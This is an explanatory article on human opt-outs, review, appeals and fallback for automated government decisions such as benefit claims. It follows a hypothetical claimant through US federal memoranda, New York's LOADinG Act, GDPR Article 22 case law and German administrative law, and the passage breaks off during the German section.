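# Human alternatives and fallback for automated government decisions

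## What counts as a human alternative to an automated decision

Governments use software to decide benefit claims, assess taxes, raise debts, set hours of home care and check identities, or to prepare such decisions for an official to sign. A human alternative is any route by which a person handles the case instead of the software. The four main forms are an opt-out before the decision, human review of the software's output, an appeal against the result, and a fallback for when the software fails or cannot handle a case. Several legal systems require one or more of these, but they differ considerably on which forms they require and which kinds of software trigger the duty.

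All four can apply to a single claim. Suppose a school cook, Mrs Pell, applies for a rent supplement open to people who earn less than $1,500 a month. She earns $1,100. Software reads her earnings from the tax authority's payroll records. Because her employer paid the December wages a week early, the software counts two payments in one assessment month, totalling $2,200, and refuses the claim. The regulations let an official move a payment to the month in which the claimant earned it, but nobody programmed that provision into the software.

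### Four routes to a person

Mrs Pell could have opted out herself when she applied by asking for a caseworker, an official who assesses individual cases and either decides them or prepares the decision. For this to work, the agency must tell applicants that the choice exists and have caseworkers who can work out her income from payslips. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, part of a non-binding blueprint that the Biden White House published in 2022, adds that the human route should be timely and that nobody should be worse off for choosing it.

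People who apply on paper or by phone may still get an automated decision. If Mrs Pell fills in a paper form and a clerk types it into the same program that handles online applications, the decision is still automated. The White House counts the paper and phone processes that remain alongside online benefit systems as a protection, and they do protect access. In Colorado, for example, applicants for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to prove their identity, and many lost access because no human option was readily available.

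Human review usually starts at the agency, where an official examines the software's output either before the refusal letter goes out or after the refusal has taken effect. Whoever reviews Mrs Pell's claim has to see the two payments and their dates as well as the total, know about the provision on early wages, and have the power to use it. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, drafted guidelines on this point. As Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises them, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. As the White House spells out, somebody must also enter the new decision in every part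 of the automated system and undo the consequences of the old one, or the program may refuse Mrs Pell again next month. Even a well-equipped reviewer may accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

Mrs Pell also has to start an appeal herself, by asking an official or a tribunal to change the refusal once she has received it. An appeal is of little use to her unless the agency has given her reasons and kept a record of how the program reached its result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, recommends that systems generate an audit trail of the whole decision path, and warns that a printout of the outcome is not a statement of reasons. If the rules have changed since December, whoever hears the appeal needs the December version, so the guide also recommends that systems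 keep old versions and be able to run them for backdated decisions.

It is less clear how much an appeal requires of the agency itself. A tribunal has its own members, who can correct the decision on Mrs Pell's claim without anyone at the agency assessing it by hand. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21 to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal against certain decisions made with AI, "when appropriate". It let them extend an existing appeals process to these decisions. An agency could plausibly comply this way without training anyone to do the work the software does.

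The agency starts a fallback when the program breaks down, when a court or a minister takes it out of service, or when a case does not fit it. A fallback differs from the other routes in the volume of claims it can send to staff. If the program goes down on the morning Mrs Pell applies, staff receive her claim along with everybody else's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to prepare for such an event so that "an appropriately trained officer can make a decision manually" and explain it to the applicant. The guide's checklist includes the question of whether officers can make manual decisions if necessary, but none of the checklist is mandatory. An agency may also hold the claims until the program returns, which requires no caseworkers but leaves Mrs Pell short of her rent in the meantime.

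Official texts do not always distinguish appeals from backup plans for system failures. The White House puts both under one heading, "fallback and escalation". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, makes continuity planning and human intervention separate duties. The Canadian approach seems more useful, since an agency with an excellent appeals office may have no plan for an outage.

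### The parts of manual capacity

An agency has manual capacity if it has the trained staff, legal authority, written procedures, usable records and time to decide cases without the automated system. It can lose any one of these while keeping the others, and the loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs a decision.

A report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, warned that badly managed AI can "hollow out the human expertise inside agencies". This can happen even if no one is laid off. People who spend years explaining a program's results without ever working one out themselves may lose the ability to do so (skill decay), and then nobody on Mrs Pell's case remembers the provision on early wages. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's standard for ordinary times is fairly low. Staff must be able to explain an automated decision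 adequately or know where to send a customer who asks about it, and they can do either without being able to make the decision themselves.

A caseworker who knows the right decision may still lack the legal power to make it. According to the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal legislation, a system that makes decisions under a statute needs express authority from parliament. The statute then typically treats each decision as the act of a nominated person, often the head of the department, who will never have seen the claimant's file. Whether anyone more junior can replace that decision depends on how the provisions on substitution are drafted. OPC tells agencies to consider how those provisions fit with the ordinary system of review, including whether a claimant can have the substituted decision reconsidered on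 its merits. If nobody settles these points, an agency could have experienced staff and complete files but no one with the authority to substitute a decision.

Formal power to override a system may also not be enough, because staff may be afraid to use it. The White House cites a hospital whose software mixed up a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she traced the error, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. The example comes from a hospital, but a junior official in a benefits office could be in the same position.

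The loss of manual procedures is less noticeable. When the law changes, the agency updates the program but not the manual caseworkers once followed, because no one uses it. After a few years, the code may be the only current account of how to assess a rent supplement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that the rules in a system follow the structure of the legislation, cite the section each one comes from, and be readable by people outside IT. The stated purpose is verification, but caseworkers could also use rules in that form to make decisions by hand.

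Records can fail in a similar way if the system stores only the figure of $2,200, because no reviewer can then discover that it consists of two payments. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants every element of a calculation to appear in the audit trail and to be available on request, which would solve Mrs Pell's problem when the system is working. In an outage, it would help only if staff could reach the trail without the failed system.

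A human alternative also needs enough staff to decide cases in time. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the Public Service Association, New Zealand's public service union, said that the Ministry of Social Development had lost hundreds of staff to cuts before a hurried law change gave it more paperwork than it could handle. Beneficiaries had their payments wrongly suspended, and the union described a backlog that "no one had the capacity to clear". The union was campaigning against the cuts, so it had an interest in blaming them. It also said that people, not software, had processed this particular change. If its account is right, though, the ministry kept its legal powers and many of its trained staff but still could not decide cases when beneficiaries needed the money. Waiting times are one of the few signs of such a shortage that outsiders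 could see. The White House wanted agencies to publish mean and maximum waits for human consideration, and to maintain the human process for as long as the automated system is in use.

A decision made by hand will not necessarily be better than an automated one. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai begin with the well-documented errors and biases of human judgment in public administration, which they think automation might help to overcome. The White House also conceded that a human alternative "will not always have the right answer". Mrs Pell's caseworker, for example, might misread a payslip. The narrower reason to keep manual capacity is that, without it, an agency cannot decide cases when the software is wrong or unavailable.

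### Complaint channels

A complaint channel lets people object to a decision without requiring the agency to keep the capacity to decide cases manually. Mrs Pell might ring a helpline, fill in a feedback form, or write to an ombudsman, an official who investigates grievances against public bodies. Somebody reads her complaint and passes it to the technical team, who correct the date of the payment and run the program again. She may well get her money quickly, but no caseworker has assessed her claim, and the people who handled her complaint could not have assessed it if the program had been out of service.

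In practice, the line between manual capacity and a complaint channel is blurred, because "internal review" can mean either. Where the law provides no review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to offer internal review by a member of staff, and it lists a complaint to the Ombudsman alongside tribunals and courts as an external option. Internal review is manual capacity if the reviewer reworks Mrs Pell's income from her payslips, but a complaint channel if the reviewer only reruns the automated calculation.

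The design of a law can also affect how often agencies need to involve people in decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as saying that the country's recent reform moved the rules "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A prohibition requires an agency to involve people in every case that no exception covers, while a right of challenge requires this only in cases that somebody challenges. Many people with good grounds for a challenge may never make one.

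The test of any rule that promises a human route is whether it keeps the agency able to decide claims by hand if the software had to be switched off tomorrow. The agency would have to decide Mrs Pell's claim lawfully and before her rent falls due, along with all the other claims that week. If it couldn't, the rule may have given her only a way to complain.

### Which software a rule covers

A rule can do neither if it does not cover the software in question, so its definitions matter. In an automated decision, software wholly or mainly makes the decision. In decision support, it recommends, scores or calculates, and an official formally decides. The two are hard to tell apart when an official confirms two hundred of the program's refusals in a day. In the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments*, officials reviewing their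 own directive found the distinction between recommending and making a decision unclear and said that the wording had caused confusion.

Software also differs in where its rules come from. Robotic process automation (RPA) follows fixed rules written by people to carry out clerical steps between existing computer systems, such as copying Mrs Pell's earnings from the tax authority's screen to the benefit agency's. The program that compared her earnings with the limit also followed rules written by people. Machine learning derives its rules from data. For example, a model might give her claim a fraud score based on how closely it resembles past claims that turned out to be false.

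OMB's definition of AI excludes RPA and any other system that runs only on human-defined rules, so the memorandum's provisions on human review and appeal would not cover the agency's refusal of Mrs Pell. They would apply if the agency had refused her mainly because of a machine-learned fraud score, even though the harm to her would be the same. The system would then count as high-impact AI, the category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

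Canada draws the line differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to robotic process automation and rules-based systems, even where an officer makes the final decision. It excludes plain calculations and clear legislated criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, because these do not replace anyone's judgment. Mrs Pell's case would be arguable, because the income limit is a legislated criterion but deciding whether to move a payment to another month seems to require an official's judgment.

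Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if "no meaningful human involvement" went into taking it. *Humans in the Lead*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, points out that human review is therefore both a duty and the measure of whether a decision is solely automated. An agency that puts a person into the process may therefore take its decisions outside the safeguards for solely automated ones. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, gives an example from before the Act. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most benefits in Britain, maintained that it made no automated decisions and only used automation to replace rules-based processing. JUSTICE noted that the data protection safeguards of the time did not cover the department's systems, because they applied only to decisions without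 human involvement.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts show what an agency must provide and to whom, but not whether it does so. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations subject to the same law implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Workload figures show how many people opt out or appeal and how long they wait. These figures can be used to estimate how many staff a rule occupies, but they rarely show whether those staff decide cases afresh or rerun the program. Surveys and audits can show whether agencies have written plans and trained staff, though the plans may never have been tested. A case study of an agency that lost its software comes closest to a direct test of manual capacity, but agencies in trouble attract researchers and may not be typical. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as the effect of a machine's recommendation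 on a reviewer's answer, though usually with simpler tasks and lower stakes than a caseworker faces.

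## United States federal rules from 2022 to 2026

The federal rules on human alternatives began as advice in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022 after a year of public consultation. One of its five principles was "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback". Under this principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person "where appropriate", depending on what they could reasonably expect in the setting and how badly the system might harm them. They should also get timely human consideration through a "fallback and escalation process" if the system failed, produced an error, or affected them in ways they wanted to contest. This process should be maintained, and its operators should have appropriate training.

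OMB later turned much of the principle into requirements for federal agencies, but it left out the part about system failure, the part that depends most on keeping staff who can do the system's work.

### From advice to requirement

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order listed practices that OMB should take from the Blueprint and from a technical framework, including notice of the use of AI, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. It did not list an opt-out, but OMB included one when it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, in March 2024. Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the wording from one document to the next in *The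 OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*.

The opt-out applied to "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output served as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt a list of minimum practices for such AI or stop using it. OMB wrote that the memorandum created no rights for the public, so an applicant could not have sued on the basis of it.

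### The opt-out of 2024

M-24-10 required agencies to "provide and maintain" a convenient way for people to opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative. The option had to be prominent, readily available and accessible. OMB considered it especially critical where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where the lack of one would limit access to a service. The duty lasted as long as the agency used the AI, so in practice it would have kept some caseworkers in their jobs. The number depended on how many applicants asked for a human, and OMB did not set a minimum number of staff or a maximum wait.

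Agencies had to offer the opt-out only "where practicable" and where other law allowed it. They did not have to offer it for AI that they used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct criminal investigations. If a machine-learned fraud score had led the agency to deny Mrs Pell's claim, the agency would not have had to offer her a human assessment of the risk instead, but it would still have had to tell her about the adverse decision and how to contact somebody about it. Biometric identity checks could fall under other guidance that did require an opt-out. For example, travellers can decline the face scans at US airports.

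The chief AI officer, a senior official whom every agency had to appoint, could also waive the opt-out if the human service would be less fair, for instance because it disadvantaged a protected group, or if providing it would cause the agency "undue hardship". The first ground has some merit, given the biases of human judgment that Coglianese and Lai describe. The second is more troubling. An agency that had let its caseworkers go would find an opt-out much harder to provide than one that had kept them, so it could seek a waiver because of its own staff cuts. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, but the clause did not exclude hardship that the agency had caused itself.

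The opt-out requirement applied to agencies for only about four months, from December 2024 until OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025. It may never have applied to some uses, because OMB could extend the deadline for a particular system by up to a year. Agencies therefore had little time to learn how many people would opt for a human decision.

### A fallback for appeals only

M-24-10 also separately required agencies, where practicable, to provide timely human consideration, and a remedy if appropriate, "via a fallback and escalation system" for anyone who wanted to appeal or contest the AI's negative impacts. Friedler and Selbst compare this passage with the Blueprint's to show how closely OMB followed it, and most of the phrasing matches. But the Blueprint also covered cases where a system fails or produces an error, while OMB kept only appeals, so the "fallback" in M-24-10 was an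 appeal process.

OMB let agencies meet this duty through an existing appeals process, and still does. Where the law or practical obstacles ruled out an appeal, the agency had to create another way for humans to oversee the AI. A committee that audited a sample of decisions could meet this requirement, even if it never reopened any of them.

The minimum practices covered failure in two other places. Agencies had to identify decisions that the AI could not take without additional human oversight, and if nobody could intervene immediately, the AI needed a "fail-safe" to minimise the risk of significant harm. By this OMB meant something like an automatic safety mechanism. A benefits agency could presumably comply by using a program that stops issuing refusals when something looks wrong. This would protect claimants from a bad decision, but they would still need a sound decision on their claims.

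A footnote also made agencies responsible for retiring existing AI "without significant disruptions to essential government functions". A benefits agency would seem to need another way of deciding claims to do this, but OMB left the method to the agency. The memorandum did not cover problems common to all software, such as ordinary outages, which left them to the federal standards on IT contingency planning.

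### What OMB kept and dropped in 2025

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025 and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to revise its memorandum within sixty days. On 3 April, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. OMB merged the rights-impacting category and a parallel one for safety into a single category called high-impact AI, and considerably changed the practices that affect human alternatives.

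| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Agencies must offer one where practicable, subject to exceptions and waivers | No general duty; pilots must offer one "when possible" |
| Individual notice | Agencies must tell people when AI results in an adverse decision about them | No duty |
| Review and appeal | Timely human consideration "where practicable" | Timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate" |
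| Fail-safe | Necessary where nobody can intervene immediately | Necessary "when practicable" and consistent with existing practice |
| Operator training | How to interpret and act on the output, and how to combat automation bias | How to interpret and act on the output, and how to manage risks |
| AI that does not meet the minimum practices | Agencies must stop using it until it does | Agencies must safely discontinue it |

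In 2024, an agency needed a fail-safe when human intervention was impracticable, whereas now it needs one only if the fail-safe itself is practicable. Under both memoranda, staff learn to work with the AI's output but don't have to practise the task without it.

The loss of individual notice weakens the appeal that OMB kept. Mrs Pell can contest a refusal without knowing that AI contributed to it, but she would have less reason to ask for the human review that agencies owe on AI-enabled decisions. She might also spend her appeal arguing about early wages when the problem was a fraud score.

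The remaining opt-out applies only to pilots, which are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. When possible, people must be able to opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed choice. An opt-out is easiest for an agency to offer at this stage, because the staff who did the work before are normally still doing it for everybody outside the pilot. The duty to offer a choice ends when the AI goes into general use, which is also when the agency might cut those jobs.

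M-25-21 also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs badly. This requirement seems to depend on the agency being able to manage without the system, but agencies need not say who would do the work instead. A chief AI officer may waive any minimum practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". As with the hardship waiver of 2024, an agency that can no longer decide cases by hand has a stronger claim to an exemption than one that still can.

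Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the two memoranda more notable than the changes. The definition of AI is the same, agencies still have chief AI officers and public AI inventories, and they must still adopt the minimum practices or stop using the AI. The new text is about a third shorter, and Friedler and Selbst concede that they often cannot tell whether a cut was meant to change policy or only to shorten the text. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has some stake in showing that the work lasted, but the texts support her view of the governance requirements.

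For individuals, however, the two authors describe the removal of notice and the opt-out as "targeted" and read it as a shift away from individual rights and redress. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI*, also sees a move from opt-outs towards remedies after the fact. I think removing these protections matters more for manual capacity than the continuity does.

The opt-out was the only minimum practice that required an agency to have people ready to do the whole job without the AI. A tribunal or a small review team can handle appeals, and most of the other practices, such as testing and monitoring, concerned the AI itself.

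Friedler and Selbst also explain why such memoranda leave so much open. Agencies reported more than two thousand uses of AI in 2024, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and a single technical office at OMB could not write a rule for each. OMB therefore prescribes procedures that it can check and leaves the substance to the agencies. A duty to keep enough caseworkers to clear a week's rent-supplement claims would be specific to one programme, so it would probably have to come from that programme's own law or budget.

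### Uses that fall outside the rules

M-24-10 already excluded RPA and other rule-based software, so neither memorandum covers the program that refused Mrs Pell. OMB specified that no system is too simple to count as AI, so the rules can cover a logistic regression, a basic statistical formula with weights estimated from data. Friedler and Selbst give the example of a risk score that the Department of Veterans Affairs calculates this way for its patients. A benefits system with thousands of hand-written rules is still excluded, however complex it is. The Blueprint had applied to automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a definition broad enough to include both kinds of system.

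The requirements also do not apply to machine-learning systems whose output is not a principal basis for the decision. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for adjudicating benefit claims, determining continued eligibility or detecting fraud. An agency can still determine that a particular use does not meet the definition. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that determination, after a documented risk assessment. Since 2025 another appropriate official can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

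In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, takes the view that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision where an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. Human oversight without such a review is not enough to affect the classification.

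Under OPM's interpretation, using AI to screen résumés against minimum qualifications is typically not high-impact if the AI finds and summarises the relevant documents, and an official then reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from the documents themselves. The agency must treat the use as high-impact if officials in practice approve the AI's output without that review, or record a reason that only restates the AI's.

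OPM was writing only about hiring, and it says its views are not official OMB determinations, although it consulted OMB on them. But the same test applies to benefits, so a benefits agency could plausibly argue that its caseworkers' review means the rules don't cover a tool.

OPM's guidance, if agencies follow it strictly, gives them a better reason to keep skilled staff than M-25-21 does. An official who must be able to reach the same result from the source documents has to know how to do the job and needs time to do it in every case. But agencies have to meet this condition only to avoid the high-impact label, and they can instead accept the label and offer appeals. In the same guidance, OPM urges agencies to adopt AI and to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. A summary saves little time if officials still read every application in full, so they will be tempted to rely on it, and the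 agency itself decides whether their review was independent.

### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document the minimum practices in M-25-21. Most published their compliance plans in September and October 2025, and the plans varied. Langevin reports that the Department of Labor expected to need no waivers. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, also expected none but was still working out how to grant them. It also mentioned funding and staffing pressures, according to the trade news site FedScoop. The National Law Review noted that the National Archives would allow waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

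FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies after the deadline what they had done to meet it. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA also said it had removed non-compliant uses, but its one remaining high-impact use still lacked an independent review. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

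Other agencies reclassified some uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records management system. These changes may be justified, since an office assistant may play no part in decisions about anyone's rights. Few agencies mentioned waivers. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had neither posted updated inventories nor replied.

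Compliance was patchy in earlier years too. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the actions that key federal AI rules then required. Even full compliance would reveal little about agencies' capacity to decide cases manually, because the minimum practices do not require staffing figures. An agency can record that it has an appeal process without recording how many people run it or how many cases they could decide. FedScoop does not name any agency that handed a caseload back to staff when it withdrew a system.

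Agencies must provide human review only "when appropriate", and staff shortages may also lead them to decide that it is appropriate less often. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Department of Agriculture, who told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore" to keep a human in the loop. Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, not benefit decisions, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event.

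### New York's LOADinG Act

New York State's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024. According to the newsletter Byte Back, the original version required state agencies to have meaningful human review when they used automated decision-making for certain functions, and to send impact assessments to the governor and legislature. The act also protected employees.

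New York's legislature then changed the LOADinG Act three times in 14 months. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* is a critical history of these changes from a think tank that expects the law to slow the adoption of AI. An amendment in February 2025 repealed the human review and impact assessment requirements before they took effect. A second act partly restored them that December, and a third repealed them again in February 2026. The core job protections remained in place throughout and now cover nearly every public employer in the state.

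In a memorandum of support, NYSUT (2025), the state's main teachers' union, gives a conflicting account of the first amendment. According to the union, the amendment made AI-based decision systems subject to "continued operational human review". It is therefore uncertain whether some duty of review survives elsewhere in state law, but this does not affect the job protections.

The New York State Senate published the text of the 2026 bill before the governor signed it. That text prohibits uses of AI systems that result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of public employees, which includes a cut in their normal hours, wages or benefits. It also prohibits uses that result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. Both prohibitions cover state agencies, counties, cities, towns, villages and school districts, and expire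 on 1 July 2028.

New York's law goes further than either OMB memorandum. If officers at a New York agency assess rent supplements by hand today, the agency may not give that work to a machine-learning system, even if it finds the officers other jobs. The officers keep their skills because they keep doing the work, although the unions that backed the law mainly wanted to protect jobs. The Manhattan Institute complains that the law bars AI from almost any task that civil servants now perform. If that is right, the law also preserves, as a side effect, a good deal of agencies' ability to do the work by hand.

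State law, however, excludes basic automation and rule-based systems from its definition of an AI system, so an agency could still let a program like the one that refused Mrs Pell decide who gets the rent supplement. The 2026 amendment covers more employers than the December 2025 version but apparently less software, because it strikes out "automated decision-making tools", which the earlier text had also covered.

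The ban on transfers also protects only work that employees already do. The original act also barred agencies from transferring future duties, but the legislature deleted that clause before it took effect. An agency that launches a new benefit can therefore automate it from the start, and its staff may never learn to decide claims by hand. The bans do not require an agency to fill a post when somebody retires, train a successor, or decide claims within a set time.

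They also give claimants no way to ask for a caseworker. Employees and their unions are likely to handle enforcement, through grievances and complaints to the state's labour relations board. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the act so far, though such cases often don't become public for a year or more.

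## European law on automated decisions by public bodies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives claimants a right they can enforce against the agency itself, which neither the OMB memoranda nor New York's LOADinG Act offers. The article, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone. But each member state can authorise such decisions by statute, and public bodies that automate usually rely on such a statute. National law therefore mostly determines how many caseworkers an agency has to keep, and it differs considerably between member states.

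### What Article 22 covers

Article 22(1) of the *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, as reproduced by GDPR.eu, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The processing can follow rules written by people or learned from data. Unlike OMB's definition of AI, this wording covers the program that refused Mrs Pell.

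A decision is "solely" automated if nobody with real influence over it takes part. The Article 29 Working Party's point about token gestures means that an official who confirms two hundred refusals a day without looking into them does not take those decisions out of Article 22. An official can do so by examining the case, for example by working out Mrs Pell's income from the payment dates. An agency can therefore avoid Article 22 by having competent people decide every case. It can also falsely claim that they do, and a claimant who sees only the refusal letter will find the claim hard to disprove.

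Legal effect is easy to show in benefit cases. The Working Party's guidelines give the denial of a statutory housing benefit as an example, which is similar to the decision in Mrs Pell's case. The phrase "similarly significantly affects" is vaguer. It could cover a program that picks claimants for a fraud investigation and suspends their payments in the meantime, but it is unlikely to cover one that chooses the date of a reminder letter.

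In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU treated Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. This settled a years-long disagreement among lawyers over whether people had to invoke the right before it protected them, as the word "right" suggests. Without a valid exception, an agency must therefore involve a person in every significant decision, including those about claimants who have never heard of the GDPR.

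Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data about health. An agency may base a fully automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in place. The rule affects decisions about disability benefits and care packages, which agencies can rarely assess without medical information.

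### The exception that public bodies use

Article 22(2) contains exceptions for decisions that are (a) necessary for a contract with the person concerned, (b) authorised by EU or national law, or (c) based on explicit consent.

Exception (a) rarely helps a benefits agency or a tax office, because neither acts under a contract. Exception (c), consent, is not much more useful. According to the GDPR's preamble, consent is not a valid basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one is a public authority. Mrs Pell can't freely agree to an automated decision if refusing would cost her the rent supplement. Consent is the exception that agencies are least able to use, although it would do the most for manual capacity, because an agency relying on it would need caseworkers ready for everyone who refused.

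The remaining basis is authorisation by a law that applies to the agency and lays down "suitable measures" to safeguard people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Article 22(3) requires, at a minimum, a right to human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. But that paragraph applies only "in the cases referred to in points (a) and (c)" (DPO Centre, *Article 22*), which cover contracts and explicit consent. A benefit claimant therefore lacks the express right to human intervention that a bank customer has, unless the authorising statute provides one. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* states only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

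The Dutch act implementing the GDPR allows automated decisions without profiling where they are necessary for a legal obligation or a public task. For private organisations, the act lists human intervention and the right to contest the decision as sufficient safeguards. It does not list them for administrative bodies, whose decisions people can already challenge through the ordinary objection procedure.

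The gap may be narrower than the wording suggests. The preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards that should apply "in any case", and the Court of Justice relied on that passage in *SCHUFA*. The Court also said, in its reasoning though not in its formal answer, that a law under exception (b) must include at least the three rights in Article 22(3). A national court could therefore find a statute inadequate if it gives no right to human intervention, but until one does, an agency will normally follow its statute.

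Even where the right to human intervention clearly applies, it does not guarantee a quick answer or a fresh decision. An agency generally has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. Mrs Pell's rent would probably fall due before she got an answer. The GDPR does not define "human intervention", so an agency might argue that an official who checks the inputs and reruns the program has intervened.

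### Scores that officials rely on

In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied a number and the bank decided what to do with it.

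In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing the score was an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the bureau would not owe an explanation when it had formally decided nothing.

Suppose a contractor uses machine learning to give each rent-supplement claim a fraud score, and caseworkers refuse nearly every claim with a high score. Under the same reasoning, the contractor's scoring would be an automated decision and would need a law authorizing it, even though a caseworker signs each refusal. The ruling therefore weakens the main way of avoiding Article 22, which is to have an official sign off on the result.

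The Court mentioned only contracts in its answer, so the answer did not automatically extend to public benefits. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended it to them later the same month. The country's public employment service had built a model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work, and a lower court had accepted the model because advisers made the final decisions. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and wanted to know how much the predictions actually influenced the advisers.

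Neither court set a percentage above which reliance counts as strong. An agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 would presumably need evidence that its staff often depart from the score for their own reasons. Staff can do this only if they know how to assess a claim, so agencies have a reason to keep skilled caseworkers, much as OPM's guidance on hiring gives agencies in the United States. An agency can also ask parliament for an authorising statute, which may cost less than keeping those caseworkers.

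### Explanations that people can use

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court considered what people can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found her not creditworthy. She requested access to her information under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

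In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

An explanation of that kind would show Mrs Pell the mistake. The agency would have to tell her something like "we counted two wage payments in December, and with one payment you would have qualified". To do so, it must have stored the two payments separately and have a contract that lets it see how a supplier's software works. If the supplier or the agency claims trade secrecy, the agency must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against her interest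 in an explanation.

The duty protects records and makes appeals more useful. It does little to protect the rest of manual capacity, because a program can write the sentence about the two payments as easily as a caseworker can.

### Germany

Germany's general rule on automated administrative decisions is section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, or VwVfG), in force since 2017. An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a separate legal provision permits it for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion here means a choice between several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment is latitude in applying an indefinite legal term, such as a person's suitability for a post.

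Where the law leaves officials a choice, they have to make it in every case, even if nobody asks them to. This gives them regular practice at deciding cases, as New York's ban on transferring work does.

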